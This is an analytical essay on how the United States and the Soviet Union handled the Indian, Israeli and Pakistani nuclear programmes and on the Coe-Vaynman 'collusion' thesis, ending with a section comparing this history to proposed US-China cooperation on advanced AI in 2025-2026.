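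The Americans knew the danger but did not foresee the test. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* quotes an official post-mortem that found "no sense of urgency" about whether India was preparing one. Better intelligence probably would not have helped much. The heavy water was already in India, which mined its own uranium and had a reprocessing plant. Washington could have threatened to stop fuel for Tarapur, an American-built power station near Bombay, but this would have put India's electricity supply at risk without affecting the CIRUS reactor.

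Canada suspended its nuclear aid within days of India's 1974 nuclear test, but the United States kept supplying fuel for the Tarapur power plant. In 1980 President Carter approved another 38 tonnes over the objections of US nuclear regulators, partly because he wanted India's goodwill after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Moscow had lobbied India hard to join the treaty, but it did not publicly criticize the test, and Soviet newspapers stressed that the explosion was peaceful. An American assessment cited in *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia* (Topychkanov, 2025) found no sign that Moscow had known in advance. The assessment listed recent Soviet nuclear supplies as 45 tons of heavy water worth $4 million, a large computer and some laboratory equipment. This was much less than Canada or the United States had provided.

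A Soviet disarmament official gave Hungarian diplomats a different story three months later. He claimed that India had told Moscow of its plans and that Moscow had applied "strong pressure" against them (Ágoston 1974, *Telegram No. 84, Permanent Mission of Hungary to the U.N. in Geneva*). But Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's position was weak that spring, and the test had strengthened it. Her fall, he said, "would have caused much more serious harm". He also thought the test reduced China's influence on smaller Asian countries.

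His claim may be true, but it was also convenient for a Soviet official to make. If it is true, Moscow kept quiet about a friend's test in 1974 but reported an enemy's preparations in 1977. In either case, he was explaining that his government valued its ties with India more than nonproliferation. India was the Soviet Union's main partner in Asia against China and the United States, and *The Main Drivers of Soviet Foreign Policy Towards India, 1955–1991* (2024) identifies both countries among the concerns behind Soviet policy.

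In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India about 200 tonnes of heavy water for a power station in Rajasthan, which Canada had stopped supporting. India wanted to cover the sale by amending its inspection agreement with Canada. The Soviet Union and Canada both refused, according to an American cable in the Ford Library, and India eventually accepted stricter safeguards. This was one of the few times that Soviet pressure visibly changed Indian policy. Inspectors could track the Soviet heavy water, but the sale left India more of its own heavy water for reactors they could not enter, including CIRUS.

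Moscow held to these terms. It refused to sell India a reactor without safeguards when Rajiv Gandhi, Indira's son and successor, visited in 1985, according to a Hungarian report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1985). In 1988 it agreed to supply two power reactors, with inspections limited to those reactors, and it leased India a nuclear-powered submarine. Topychkanov quotes a Soviet diplomat who in 1987 called an Indian bomb "nearly inevitable". The diplomat feared that other countries would follow India's example and that Moscow would get the blame.

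### Pakistan's bomb and American aid

In the war of 1971, India helped East Pakistan break away and become Bangladesh. After this defeat and India's nuclear test three years later, Pakistani leaders had little faith in foreign protection. In June 1974 State Department analysts predicted that Pakistan would try to build a bomb. Kissinger had accepted Israel's bomb, but in 1975 and 1976 he pressed Pakistan to give up a reprocessing plant it was buying from France. France stopped the sale in 1978. But Pakistan had another route to a bomb, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch centrifuge company, had come home with designs and lists of suppliers and was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta.

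In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment, the 1976 law on enrichment and reprocessing. Eight months later Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the only practical route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being", as Brands recalls in Maddux and Macdonald.

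| Date | American decision | Value |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Most aid cut off over enrichment | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| January 1980 | New aid offered over two years | $400 million, which Pakistan refused |
| 1981 | Six-year programme of military credits and economic aid | $3.2 billion |
| 1987 | Another six-year programme, which the 1990 cut-off ended early | $4.02 billion |
| October 1990 | New military and most economic aid cut off | More than $500 million a year |

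General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, dismissed Carter's offer as "peanuts". The Reagan package was worth more than two and a half times as much each year, and the United States also agreed to sell Pakistan forty F-16 fighters. In December 1981 Congress allowed the president to exempt Pakistan from the Symington Amendment for six years, but a nuclear test would still end the aid.

The administration then tried to slow the programme without risking the alliance. In 1984 Reagan asked Zia not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, but Pakistan later exceeded that level. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Pakistan could therefore assemble the means to build a bomb and still receive aid, as long as it did not possess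 one. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certification every year from 1985 to 1989.

By 1987 the certificate was hard to defend. Zia told *Time* that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished, and American customs agents arrested a man trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. Another 1985 law required the United States to cut off aid over that kind of smuggling, but Reagan waived it in January 1988. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to issue the certificate, the aid stopped, and Washington withheld F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for.

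The timing suggests that Pakistan lost its protection because the United States no longer needed its help against the Soviet army. But intelligence reports had also become more alarming by 1990, so the end of the Afghan war may not be the only reason.

Moscow had little to offer Pakistan except withdrawal from Afghanistan, and for nine years it cared more about keeping its position there than about restoring American pressure on Pakistan. At the United Nations, each superpower favoured its partner. By Topychkanov's count, the United States backed Pakistan's resolutions for a nuclear-free zone in South Asia every year after 1977. India opposed the idea, and the Soviet Union abstained.

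### Late warning, home production and valued friends

Washington learned of the Israeli and Pakistani programs in time to act. It received a correct report on Dimona about six years before Israel had a device. It had identified Pakistan's enrichment plant by early 1979, and Pakistan probably could not have assembled a bomb until the mid-1980s. India's test in May 1974 surprised Washington, but Topychkanov notes that American analysts had predicted in 1964 that India would decide to build a bomb within one to three years.

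An earlier warning might have helped most with Pakistan, while Khan was still buying his first equipment. Yogesh Joshi, writing for India's Observer Research Foundation, points out that Indian intelligence also missed him in its reports of 1975 and 1976. With an earlier warning, India could have put diplomatic pressure on Pakistan or attacked the programme while it was still small.

Independence from foreign supply explains India's case best. By 1974 no supplier could have stopped India's test by refusing the next delivery, although the country's new power reactors still needed heavy water. An article in Foreign Policy (1986) argued that India needed heavy water as much in the 1980s as it had for its first device. Israel's reactor came from France, so the United States had no fuel or equipment at Dimona to withhold. Pakistan needed foreign help throughout, but it bought parts from many Western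 companies and received a bomb design from China, and neither superpower could control all these sources.

The United States had stronger leverage outside the nuclear trade, through aircraft for Israel and aid for Pakistan, but chose not to use it when it needed their friendship more. Kissinger pressed Pakistan to stop when it was years from a bomb, but helped to drop the matter with Israel when it already had one. What he knew about their programmes does not easily explain this difference. The State Department's worry about peace talks better explains the treatment of Israel, though nobody has found a document giving Nixon's own reasons.

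The United States still asked friendly states to keep quiet about their bombs and not to test them. Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work Maddux and Macdonald discuss, count this as partial success, because a state that does not test alarms its neighbours less. Brands wonders whether they overstate American opposition to Pakistan's bomb. Pakistan did not test while the aid lasted, but fear of losing the aid cannot have been its only reason, because it held off for more than seven years after the aid stopped and tested in May 1998 only after India had done so.

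### Which failures the rivalry caused

The superpowers' rivalry did the clearest damage in Pakistan. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States gave up its attempt to stop the Pakistani programme and replaced sanctions with billions of dollars in aid, which paid for many of Pakistan's conventional weapons. Joshi thinks that without the invasion the programme could have given way to American pressure. He may be right, but eight months of sanctions had produced no visible concession, and the programme was a response to India, which the sanctions did nothing to restrain. Pakistan might well have built the bomb even without the rivalry.

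India would probably have tested a nuclear device even without the US–Soviet rivalry. Its leaders feared China, which neither superpower controlled by then, and they had failed to get security guarantees from Moscow, Washington or London. The superpowers' competition for India's friendship mattered more after the test, when it reduced the consequences India faced: Moscow declined to criticise the test, and Carter kept the Tarapur reactors supplied with fuel.

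The Cold War's effect on the Israeli case is harder to judge. Israel could not have turned to Moscow for protection, so American officials did not have to fear losing it to the Soviets. Even without the Cold War, they would have wanted to save their influence over Israel for peace talks, and Israel would have had support in Congress. But Soviet weapons in Egypt and Syria made a strong Israel more useful to Nixon, and fear of a Soviet guarantee to the Arabs was one reason to keep Israel's bomb secret. Israel would probably still have built the bomb without the rivalry, since it had a device before Nixon took office.

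The end of the Cold War tests these judgements only partly. In 1990 Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to support efforts against proliferation in South Asia and other tense regions, and the United States stopped its aid to Pakistan that autumn. Neither India nor Pakistan gave up its programme. But by then the superpowers were asking both countries to surrender a capability they already had, and persuading a country to do that is much harder than stopping a reactor or centrifuge plant before it works.

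## Was the treaty superpower collusion?

Washington and Moscow wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together and agreed on export rules, yet each made exceptions for governments whose friendship it needed. To explain why the arrangement still limited the spread of nuclear weapons, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman proposed in 2015 that the two powers had tacitly agreed to coerce hold-outs instead of competing for them. Other scholars give more credit to American policy, smaller states or nuclear export controls. The collusion thesis is convincing about why two rivals would need an understanding, but their dealings with particular hold-outs only partly support it.

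### Why neither force nor a bargain was enough

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two older explanations of the treaty. In one, the superpowers formed a cartel and imposed unequal rules on everyone else. In the other, the non-nuclear states struck a bargain, giving up the bomb in return for something they wanted. Coe and Vaynman think each is incomplete, and they use a game-theoretic model of how governments act, given what they expect others to do, to show how the two fit together.

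Coercion alone could not have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States put loans, reactor sales and a military alliance at risk to stop one South Korean reprocessing plant, and neither superpower could have done this to every country able to build a bomb. A bargain alone would also have failed, because a few governments want nuclear weapons whatever others do, and a bomb gives them a larger advantage if their neighbours have none. Once one of them gets a bomb, its neighbours have less reason to keep their promises not to build one.

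Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that most states complied willingly, because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, and that the superpowers coerced the rest. A hypothetical example shows how willing compliance and coercion depend on each other. Imagine twenty states could build a bomb and the superpowers are willing to stop at most five. If only four states are determined to build one, the superpowers stop them all and the other sixteen have little to fear. If eight are determined, at least three succeed. Some of the remaining twelve then start programmes too, which gives the superpowers even more states to stop.

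This willing compliance, unlike the diplomats' "grand bargain", depends mainly on each state's wish that others also forgo nuclear weapons. That would help explain why so few states have defected over the broken promise in Article VI.

The superpowers had to act together partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly to stop either from exploiting the other's efforts. Elisabeth Roehrlich explains in Maddux and Macdonald that Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted to other states' disadvantage. In Coe and Vaynman's account, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons until the 1960s, when both learned from France's quarrels with NATO and China's with Moscow how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be.

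### A game about sheltering a hold-out

A simple game with invented payoffs shows why each superpower would worry about being exploited. It is not Coe and Vaynman's model. Each superpower either presses a hold-out to give up its programme or shields it from the other's pressure. The first number in each cell is Washington's payoff and the second is Moscow's.

| | Moscow presses | Moscow shields |
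|---|---|---|
| Washington presses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Washington shields | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the superpowers play only once, each does better by shielding, whatever the other does. If the other presses, shielding brings 4 instead of 3, because the shielder wins a grateful client. If the other shields, shielding brings 1 instead of 0. Both therefore shield and get 1, although both could have had 3 by pressing.

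Repeated play can change this. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is higher for governments that are patient or expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose also that once either power shields a hold-out, both do so from then on.

Pressing in every round is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Shielding in the current round brings 4, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Pressing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + *w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/3.

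If the lone shielder's gain rises from 4 to 8, as might happen when a hold-out becomes vital in a war, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 8(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* must be at least 5/7. A government with a weight of 1/2 would get 6 from pressing in either case, but what it gets from shielding would rise from 5 to 9.

The threat to end all cooperation is unrealistic, because the two governments kept consulting each other after the Soviet Union sold nuclear supplies to Argentina and after the United States resumed aid to Pakistan. A superpower may also protect a client state for some time before its rival finds out. The table shows the weight needed under other assumptions.

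| What happens after one power shields | Weight needed if the gain is 4 | Weight needed if the gain is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation ends for good | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| Cooperation ends for good, but the rival finds out one round late | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Both shield for one round, then press again | 1/2 | No weight is enough |

Regular consultations and shared intelligence could have helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate by revealing sooner when either failed to do its part. But if they always forgave each other quickly, neither had much reason to give up a very valuable client state.

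When the gain is 8, the two powers can also do better by taking turns, with one shielding a client while the other presses. Each then averages 4 points a round instead of 3. In practice this would mean tolerating each other's favourites, such as India for Moscow and Pakistan for Washington. Two powers can therefore collude in making exceptions to a rule as well as in enforcing it, though no known document shows that Washington and Moscow made such a trade.

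### How well the evidence fits

To test their theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and they report that the reactions support their predictions. They also trace collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement. According to Leopoldo Nuti's review in Maddux and Macdonald, they find collusion in how the two powers responded to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states to accept the treaty, and refused to help or reassure governments that wanted a bomb.

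A superpower's refusal to help is good evidence of collusion only if it would have gained something by helping. Moscow had little prospect of winning South Korea, Taiwan or South Africa as a client. The superpowers had more to gain from Argentina and Pakistan, and Moscow took Argentina's business while Washington resumed aid to Pakistan. They showed the least restraint when they had the most to gain, as the game would lead one to expect.

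The Soviet Union insisted on safeguards for the reactors it offered India. This is better evidence for the thesis because India was a valued friend, but the Soviets did not require inspection of the rest of India's programme.

Silence is particularly hard to classify from a list of public reactions. A government that discovers a violation may say nothing because it is protecting a friend, or because it fears that publicity would encourage other states to build bombs, as Kissinger did when he considered keeping Israel's bomb secret.

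Other explanations may also account for which states are punished. Kaplow (2015) argues that enforcing governments consider how likely punishment is to change a violator's behaviour and how much harm would result from letting the violation continue. They judge this partly by the violator's wider record of joining non-proliferation agreements. If that is right, both superpowers might have pressed the same state because each separately reached the same judgement.

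### Historians' objections

Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on the wording of Article I, but disputes the reason. He thinks the main cause was the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States. Once both countries were vulnerable, sharing nuclear weapons with allies became too dangerous, and both governments wanted to stabilise Europe. In his view, non-proliferation was partly a result of this change.

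Nuti argues that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, citing the historian Balázs Szalontai, who found a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations saying that the treaty was "directed against" West Germany. The diplomat said that even if India or Pakistan obtained nuclear weapons, "this would not cause any serious international tension", but that a West German bomb would raise the danger of a third world war. Szalontai also found that after the invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow was willing to tolerate the prospect of an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants.

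The treaty negotiations and the soundings over China's bomb support Nuti's account of Soviet motives. Coe and Vaynman's explanation fits Washington better, since American officials saw France as a warning about what nuclear-armed allies might do. The two powers could have reached the same policy for different reasons, but those reasons would have affected their willingness to enforce it. A Soviet government that mainly wanted to restrain West Germany would have had less reason to put effort into enforcement elsewhere once West Germany had signed.

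Nuti also disputes some of the facts. Coe and Vaynman classify Italy as an early supporter of the treaty that needed no American pressure. Nuti, who has written a history of Italian nuclear policy, says that Italy fought the treaty hard and stopped resisting only in 1975. One misclassified country does not refute the theory, but the theory depends on most states having complied willingly. If several others were equally reluctant, the superpowers had to do much more persuading.

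Nuti also gives the example of Romania, citing research by Eliza Gheorghe which shows that the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow. This is evidence against Coe and Vaynman's claim that neither superpower interfered with the nuclear status of countries in the other's bloc. The superpowers were competing for a client, but only mildly, because Romania had joined the treaty and Washington was not protecting a country that refused to join.

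Coe and Vaynman also assume that only the superpowers could stop a determined state from getting the bomb. Nuti cites Israel's air attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 as counterexamples. The Syrian case is the stronger one, since Iraq continued its programme by other means after the 1981 attack.

Roehrlich asks where earlier cooperation, such as the founding of the IAEA and the 1963 test ban, fits in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The IAEA poses little problem for the theory, because the two governments were then competing to export reactors and the agency did little to restrain anyone. The test ban is harder to reconcile with it, because the ban came before the change Coe and Vaynman describe was complete, and some American officials already hoped to use it against China.

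### Whether Washington needed Moscow

The historian Francis Gavin thinks American policy may have been the most important cause of nuclear restraint in many countries. He argues that since 1945 the United States has pursued "strategies of inhibition", meaning efforts to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among both friends and enemies. It used treaties, export rules, threats of sanctions or force, and promises of protection. He ranks this effort with containing communism and promoting open markets as a main aim of American foreign policy.

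Gavin accepts that the superpowers colluded, so he and Coe differ mainly over how much the Soviet part mattered. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to American demands without any known Soviet help. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, also credit American policy with helping to keep proliferation slow, although they argue that the policy is losing its effect. But Coe objects to Miller, in Saunders and colleagues, that each superpower's restraint depended on the other's, and this objection applies to Gavin too. American policy also cannot explain the fuel controls in Eastern Europe, which Moscow imposed.

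Gavin's view complicates the charge that the superpowers refused to accept their own rule. As Gavin and colleagues note, promising to defend allies with nuclear weapons required the protector to have more of them. In that sense, the American arsenal helped keep West Germany and South Korea from building their own. It was also evidence that Washington was not keeping the disarmament pledge.

Gavin's argument is hard to test. Julia Macdonald observes in Maddux and Macdonald that his list of non-proliferation policies is so long that it is hard to say what it excludes. It includes civil nuclear cooperation and even the Multilateral Force, which Soviet leaders saw as a way of spreading nuclear weapons. Roehrlich adds that American officials had political reasons to exaggerate their consistency. Johnson's administration claimed in one paper that every administration since the war had tried to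 prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but left out Atoms for Peace.

*A subtle call to greatness* (2025) challenges the value of superpower cooperation more directly. It argues that the Cold War gave hold-outs chances to evade superpower pressure, and that its end let the United States pursue non-proliferation more vigorously. It studies the early 1990s and especially the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent, which many non-nuclear states considered unjust, but by then they had no rival bloc to turn to.

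This fits the end of American aid to Pakistan in 1990 and the stricter export rules of 1992, but it fits less well with the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 or the North Korean test of 2006. The 1995 decision also concerned states that had already given up the bomb, and keeping them in the treaty was easier than disarming a state outside it. The argument is still compatible with the collusion thesis because the two make different comparisons. Coe and Vaynman ask whether two rivals prevented more proliferation by cooperating than they would have by competing, while *A subtle call to greatness* compares a world with two superpowers to a world with one. Cooperation could have been useful during the Cold War even if American predominance later worked better.

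*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapon when the exporters of nuclear materials and technology form a cartel. When great powers compete more intensely, exporters find it harder to cooperate and nuclear weapons can spread faster. This argument helps explain the sales of the 1950s and the importance of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the group's main dissenters were France and West Germany, both American allies, so an understanding with Moscow could not have closed the market. The argument is also weaker for a country like India, which by 1974 could make most of what it needed for a bomb.

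### Bargains with smaller states

Smaller states had more influence than the collusion thesis suggests. The thesis holds that the superpowers decided whom to coerce and everyone else either complied or resisted. But Mexico and Sweden won changes to the text, and many governments bargained privately over the terms on which they would join.

Daniel Verdier, a political scientist, built a model around these private terms. He sorts states by what compliance would cost them.

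- States that lose little by giving up the bomb join on the treaty's general terms.
- States that lose somewhat more join only after a superpower offers them something extra in a separate agreement.
- States that would lose most are not worth buying. The superpowers leave them out of the treaty and punish them for staying out.

Verdier tested his predictions on data about which states joined the treaty. Several states clearly fit the middle group. Washington gave West Germany a permanent part in NATO's nuclear planning, and Moscow obtained North Korea's signature in 1985 by promising power reactors. North Korea also shows that a state can accept an inducement, or the promise of one, and still pursue a bomb. The prediction about punishment is less accurate, because Israel and India stayed outside the treaty and were punished little for it.

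Verdier agrees with Coe and Vaynman that the superpowers treated different states differently. They disagree about the states that were hard to persuade. The collusion thesis holds that the superpowers try to stop these states from acquiring nuclear weapons, while in Verdier's model they can accept the consequences of leaving a few outside the treaty. Israel, India and Pakistan look more like Verdier's excluded states than like hold-outs that the two powers jointly coerced.

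In 2013 Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka described a "nonproliferation complex" of university programmes, research institutes, foundations and government departments that treats non-proliferation and disarmament as goals nobody could oppose. They argue that this apparent agreement hides the advantages that the strongest nuclear states get from the policy. Their criticism does not explain why a particular country gave up a weapons programme, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a rule serves everyone because most governments have signed it. The collusion thesis raises the same problem more openly, since it holds that the rule worked because of the superpowers' self-interest.

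### Does membership itself restrain states?

Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and no more than six members have sought nuclear weapons at any one time. The treaty appears to have succeeded, though most members may have held back for reasons unrelated to joining.

Treaty members can be less likely than outsiders to have weapons programmes even if the treaty has changed no state's behaviour. For example, if eighty of a hundred states have no interest in a bomb and join the treaty, while the other twenty stay out and ten of them start weapons programmes, then no member has a programme but half of the outsiders do.

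Comparing members with outsiders can also understate the treaty's effect. Suppose the treaty makes the superpowers more willing to punish outsiders, and only two of the twenty now start programmes. The gap between members and outsiders falls from 50 percentage points to 10, so membership seems to matter less, although the treaty has prevented eight programmes. If the collusion thesis is right, this error could be serious, because much of the pressure falls on states that refuse to join. This may partly explain why Coe and Vaynman infer that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, while earlier studies had not found this.

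In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the first problem. They estimated each state's general willingness to accept treaties from its behaviour towards other agreements, then adjusted for it. Treaty members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons after this adjustment. This strengthens the case that joining has some effect of its own, but the method is imperfect because a government may readily sign treaties on trade or human rights and still refuse one that would bar it from acquiring a weapon it wants.

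Membership may also matter more at some times than at others. Kaplow (2014) proposes that states use an agreement's track record to predict its performance, and that the record influences them most when their own restraint depends on others' restraint. If so, a new nuclear state would weaken compliance most among its neighbours and rivals. A simple comparison of all members with all non-members would not show that difference.

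### What would separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, because the same threat could be part of American policy, a bargain and a superpower understanding. But each implies that historians should find different evidence.

| Explanation | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Each power gives up a client it could have won, expecting its rival to do the same | Files showing that the rival's behaviour played no part in these decisions |
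| American policy | Results follow a state's dependence on Washington | Dependent states holding out because Moscow sheltered them |
| Competition among suppliers | Programmes advance faster when exporters compete | Buyers making equal progress after exporters agree on controls |
| Bargain among states | Restraint weakens when others break their promises | Restraint continuing after serious violations nearby |
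| Tailored inducements | Reluctant states join after private offers | Reluctant states joining without any offer |

Soviet files on Argentina and India would be especially useful for testing the collusion thesis. If officials discussing a sale in 1980 asked whether it would lead Washington to protect another hold-out, they were thinking as Coe and Vaynman suggest, even though they went ahead with it. If they discussed only grain, money and the chance to embarrass Washington, the thesis would be weaker. American files on Pakistan could similarly show whether officials expected Moscow to retaliate by relaxing its own controls.

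On present evidence, the collusion thesis explains the common rules better than it explains how the two powers treated individual hold-outs. They clearly coordinated the treaty text and the export guidelines, but even when they acted against South Africa, neither lost a client.

### The case for reviving cooperation

Macdonald asked in her review what would happen if the United States could no longer afford to enforce non-proliferation, and whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with it. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that the United States, Russia and China all still have good reason to work together. In January 2026, a few weeks before New START expired, the brief recommended that Washington accept a Russian offer to extend the treaty for a year with added verification, revive direct lines of communication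 with Russia and China, and begin three-way talks on limiting certain weapons to equal numbers.

The argument is based on self-interest. Russian and Chinese nuclear expansion is drawing the United States into a larger arms race, and American allies near both countries might respond by building their own bombs. Joint sanctions work better than American sanctions alone because they close more of a target's routes to materials and markets. Joint offers are also more attractive because more than one power backs them. Petrovics points out that the superpowers reached many of their earlier agreements during periods of deep distrust.

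But states now have more to gain from protecting a hold-out. Russia has bought arms from North Korea and Iran for its war in Ukraine, and it now resists pressure on both. *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024) also links the war to the breakdown of American and Russian alignment on those two countries. China buys more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020, according to the Quincy Institute brief, and has called for relief from sanctions on North Korea since 2018. The United States has also given Russia and China reasons to distrust it by leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, leaving a missile treaty with Russia in 2019, and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

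In the game, the war may have raised Russia's gain from shielding from about 4 to about 8. Petrovics makes a good case that all three powers would be better off cooperating, but this was also true of the two players who both shielded and got 1 instead of 3. A shared interest is not enough if each can do still better by defecting. Petrovics does not explain what would make Russia give up North Korean arms while it is still fighting.

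An end to the war could reduce that temptation. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, drew on three historical cases and judged the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with either Russia or China "very dim", but saw no reason to assume they would remain that way. Enforcement is also harder with three powers than it was with two during the Cold War. Even if Washington and Moscow agreed to press North Korea again, trade with China could sustain the North Korean government.

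## Whether the United States and China could do the same with advanced AI

On 14 May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the two AI superpowers" would start talking about how to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence from non-state actors. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) also quotes him as saying that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. The two governments are competing to build a technology that both would rather keep from some others, much as Washington and Moscow were in the 1960s. So far they have publicly agreed on little more than exchanging views and warning each other of serious incidents. Joint limits on other countries have only been proposed, and several of the proposals would limit the United States and China too.

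### Proposals modelled on non-proliferation

A much-discussed case for joint restriction is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper argues that all nations share an interest in denying advanced computer chips to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts many more countries, because it forbids the bomb to all but five of its members, and so to countries such as Sweden and Japan.

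They want governments to track chips by monitoring shipments, counting stocks and building in features that reveal a chip's location. Developers would protect their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from theft. AI companies would also detect and refuse dangerous requests, just as laboratories that make DNA to order screen orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the United States and China to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate through AI, using cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify compliance. They also reject a single American project to build superintelligence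 (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work) because China would probably move to stop it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, proposes binding the leaders in AI by agreement. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives major governments example text for stopping anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI admits that the draft's numerical limits are guesses and suggests that governments could settle such details outside the main text, as each member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty settled its inspections with the IAEA. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from that treaty to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

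Another draft treaty deals directly with hold-outs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes its first article, under which each party gives up superintelligence and agrees to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against its development in states outside the treaty. The words "not impede" would forbid one power from sheltering a hold-out from another, but the article exempts nobody. The same paper finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, makes a far fuller case that superintelligence is dangerous than that an immediate treaty is the remedy.

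### Objections to the comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues think that writers who compare AI to electricity or the printing press miss the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and reject non-proliferation as a model for policy. They argue that governments could not enforce it, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a given capability keeps falling, and that concentrating AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse.

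Some Chinese experts object more to an exempt group than to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, wrote that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. She also warned against using security to justify restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. These views are not official policy, but they suggest that Beijing could want a joint leading role but not want to be seen enforcing a monopoly.

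### Official contact up to November 2026

The two governments held one formal dialogue on AI risks in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Formal talks then lapsed until the summit of May 2026. When officials began preparing new talks, China wanted them to be technical rather than political, according to Quartz (2026). The first session of these talks took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

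On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements, which differ over the name but otherwise nearly match. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States promised another exchange "by November", and China promised one "in November".

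On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

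Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. It is unclear whether the meeting replaced the exchange due by November or officials also met separately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

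Neither government has publicly put restricting other states on the agenda. But Bessent told Axios that the talks before Xi's visit covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyberattacks or biological threats (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The September texts on the dialogue do not mention non-state actors, and neither side has promised to deny them anything.

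The incident channel is also quite different from the intelligence sharing of 1977, because Washington and Beijing would mainly report on their own models, whereas Moscow reported on a third country, South Africa.

### Chips and uranium

Advanced chips resemble bomb material in some useful ways. They are physical objects, very few companies can make them, and training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of them. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly compare them to uranium.

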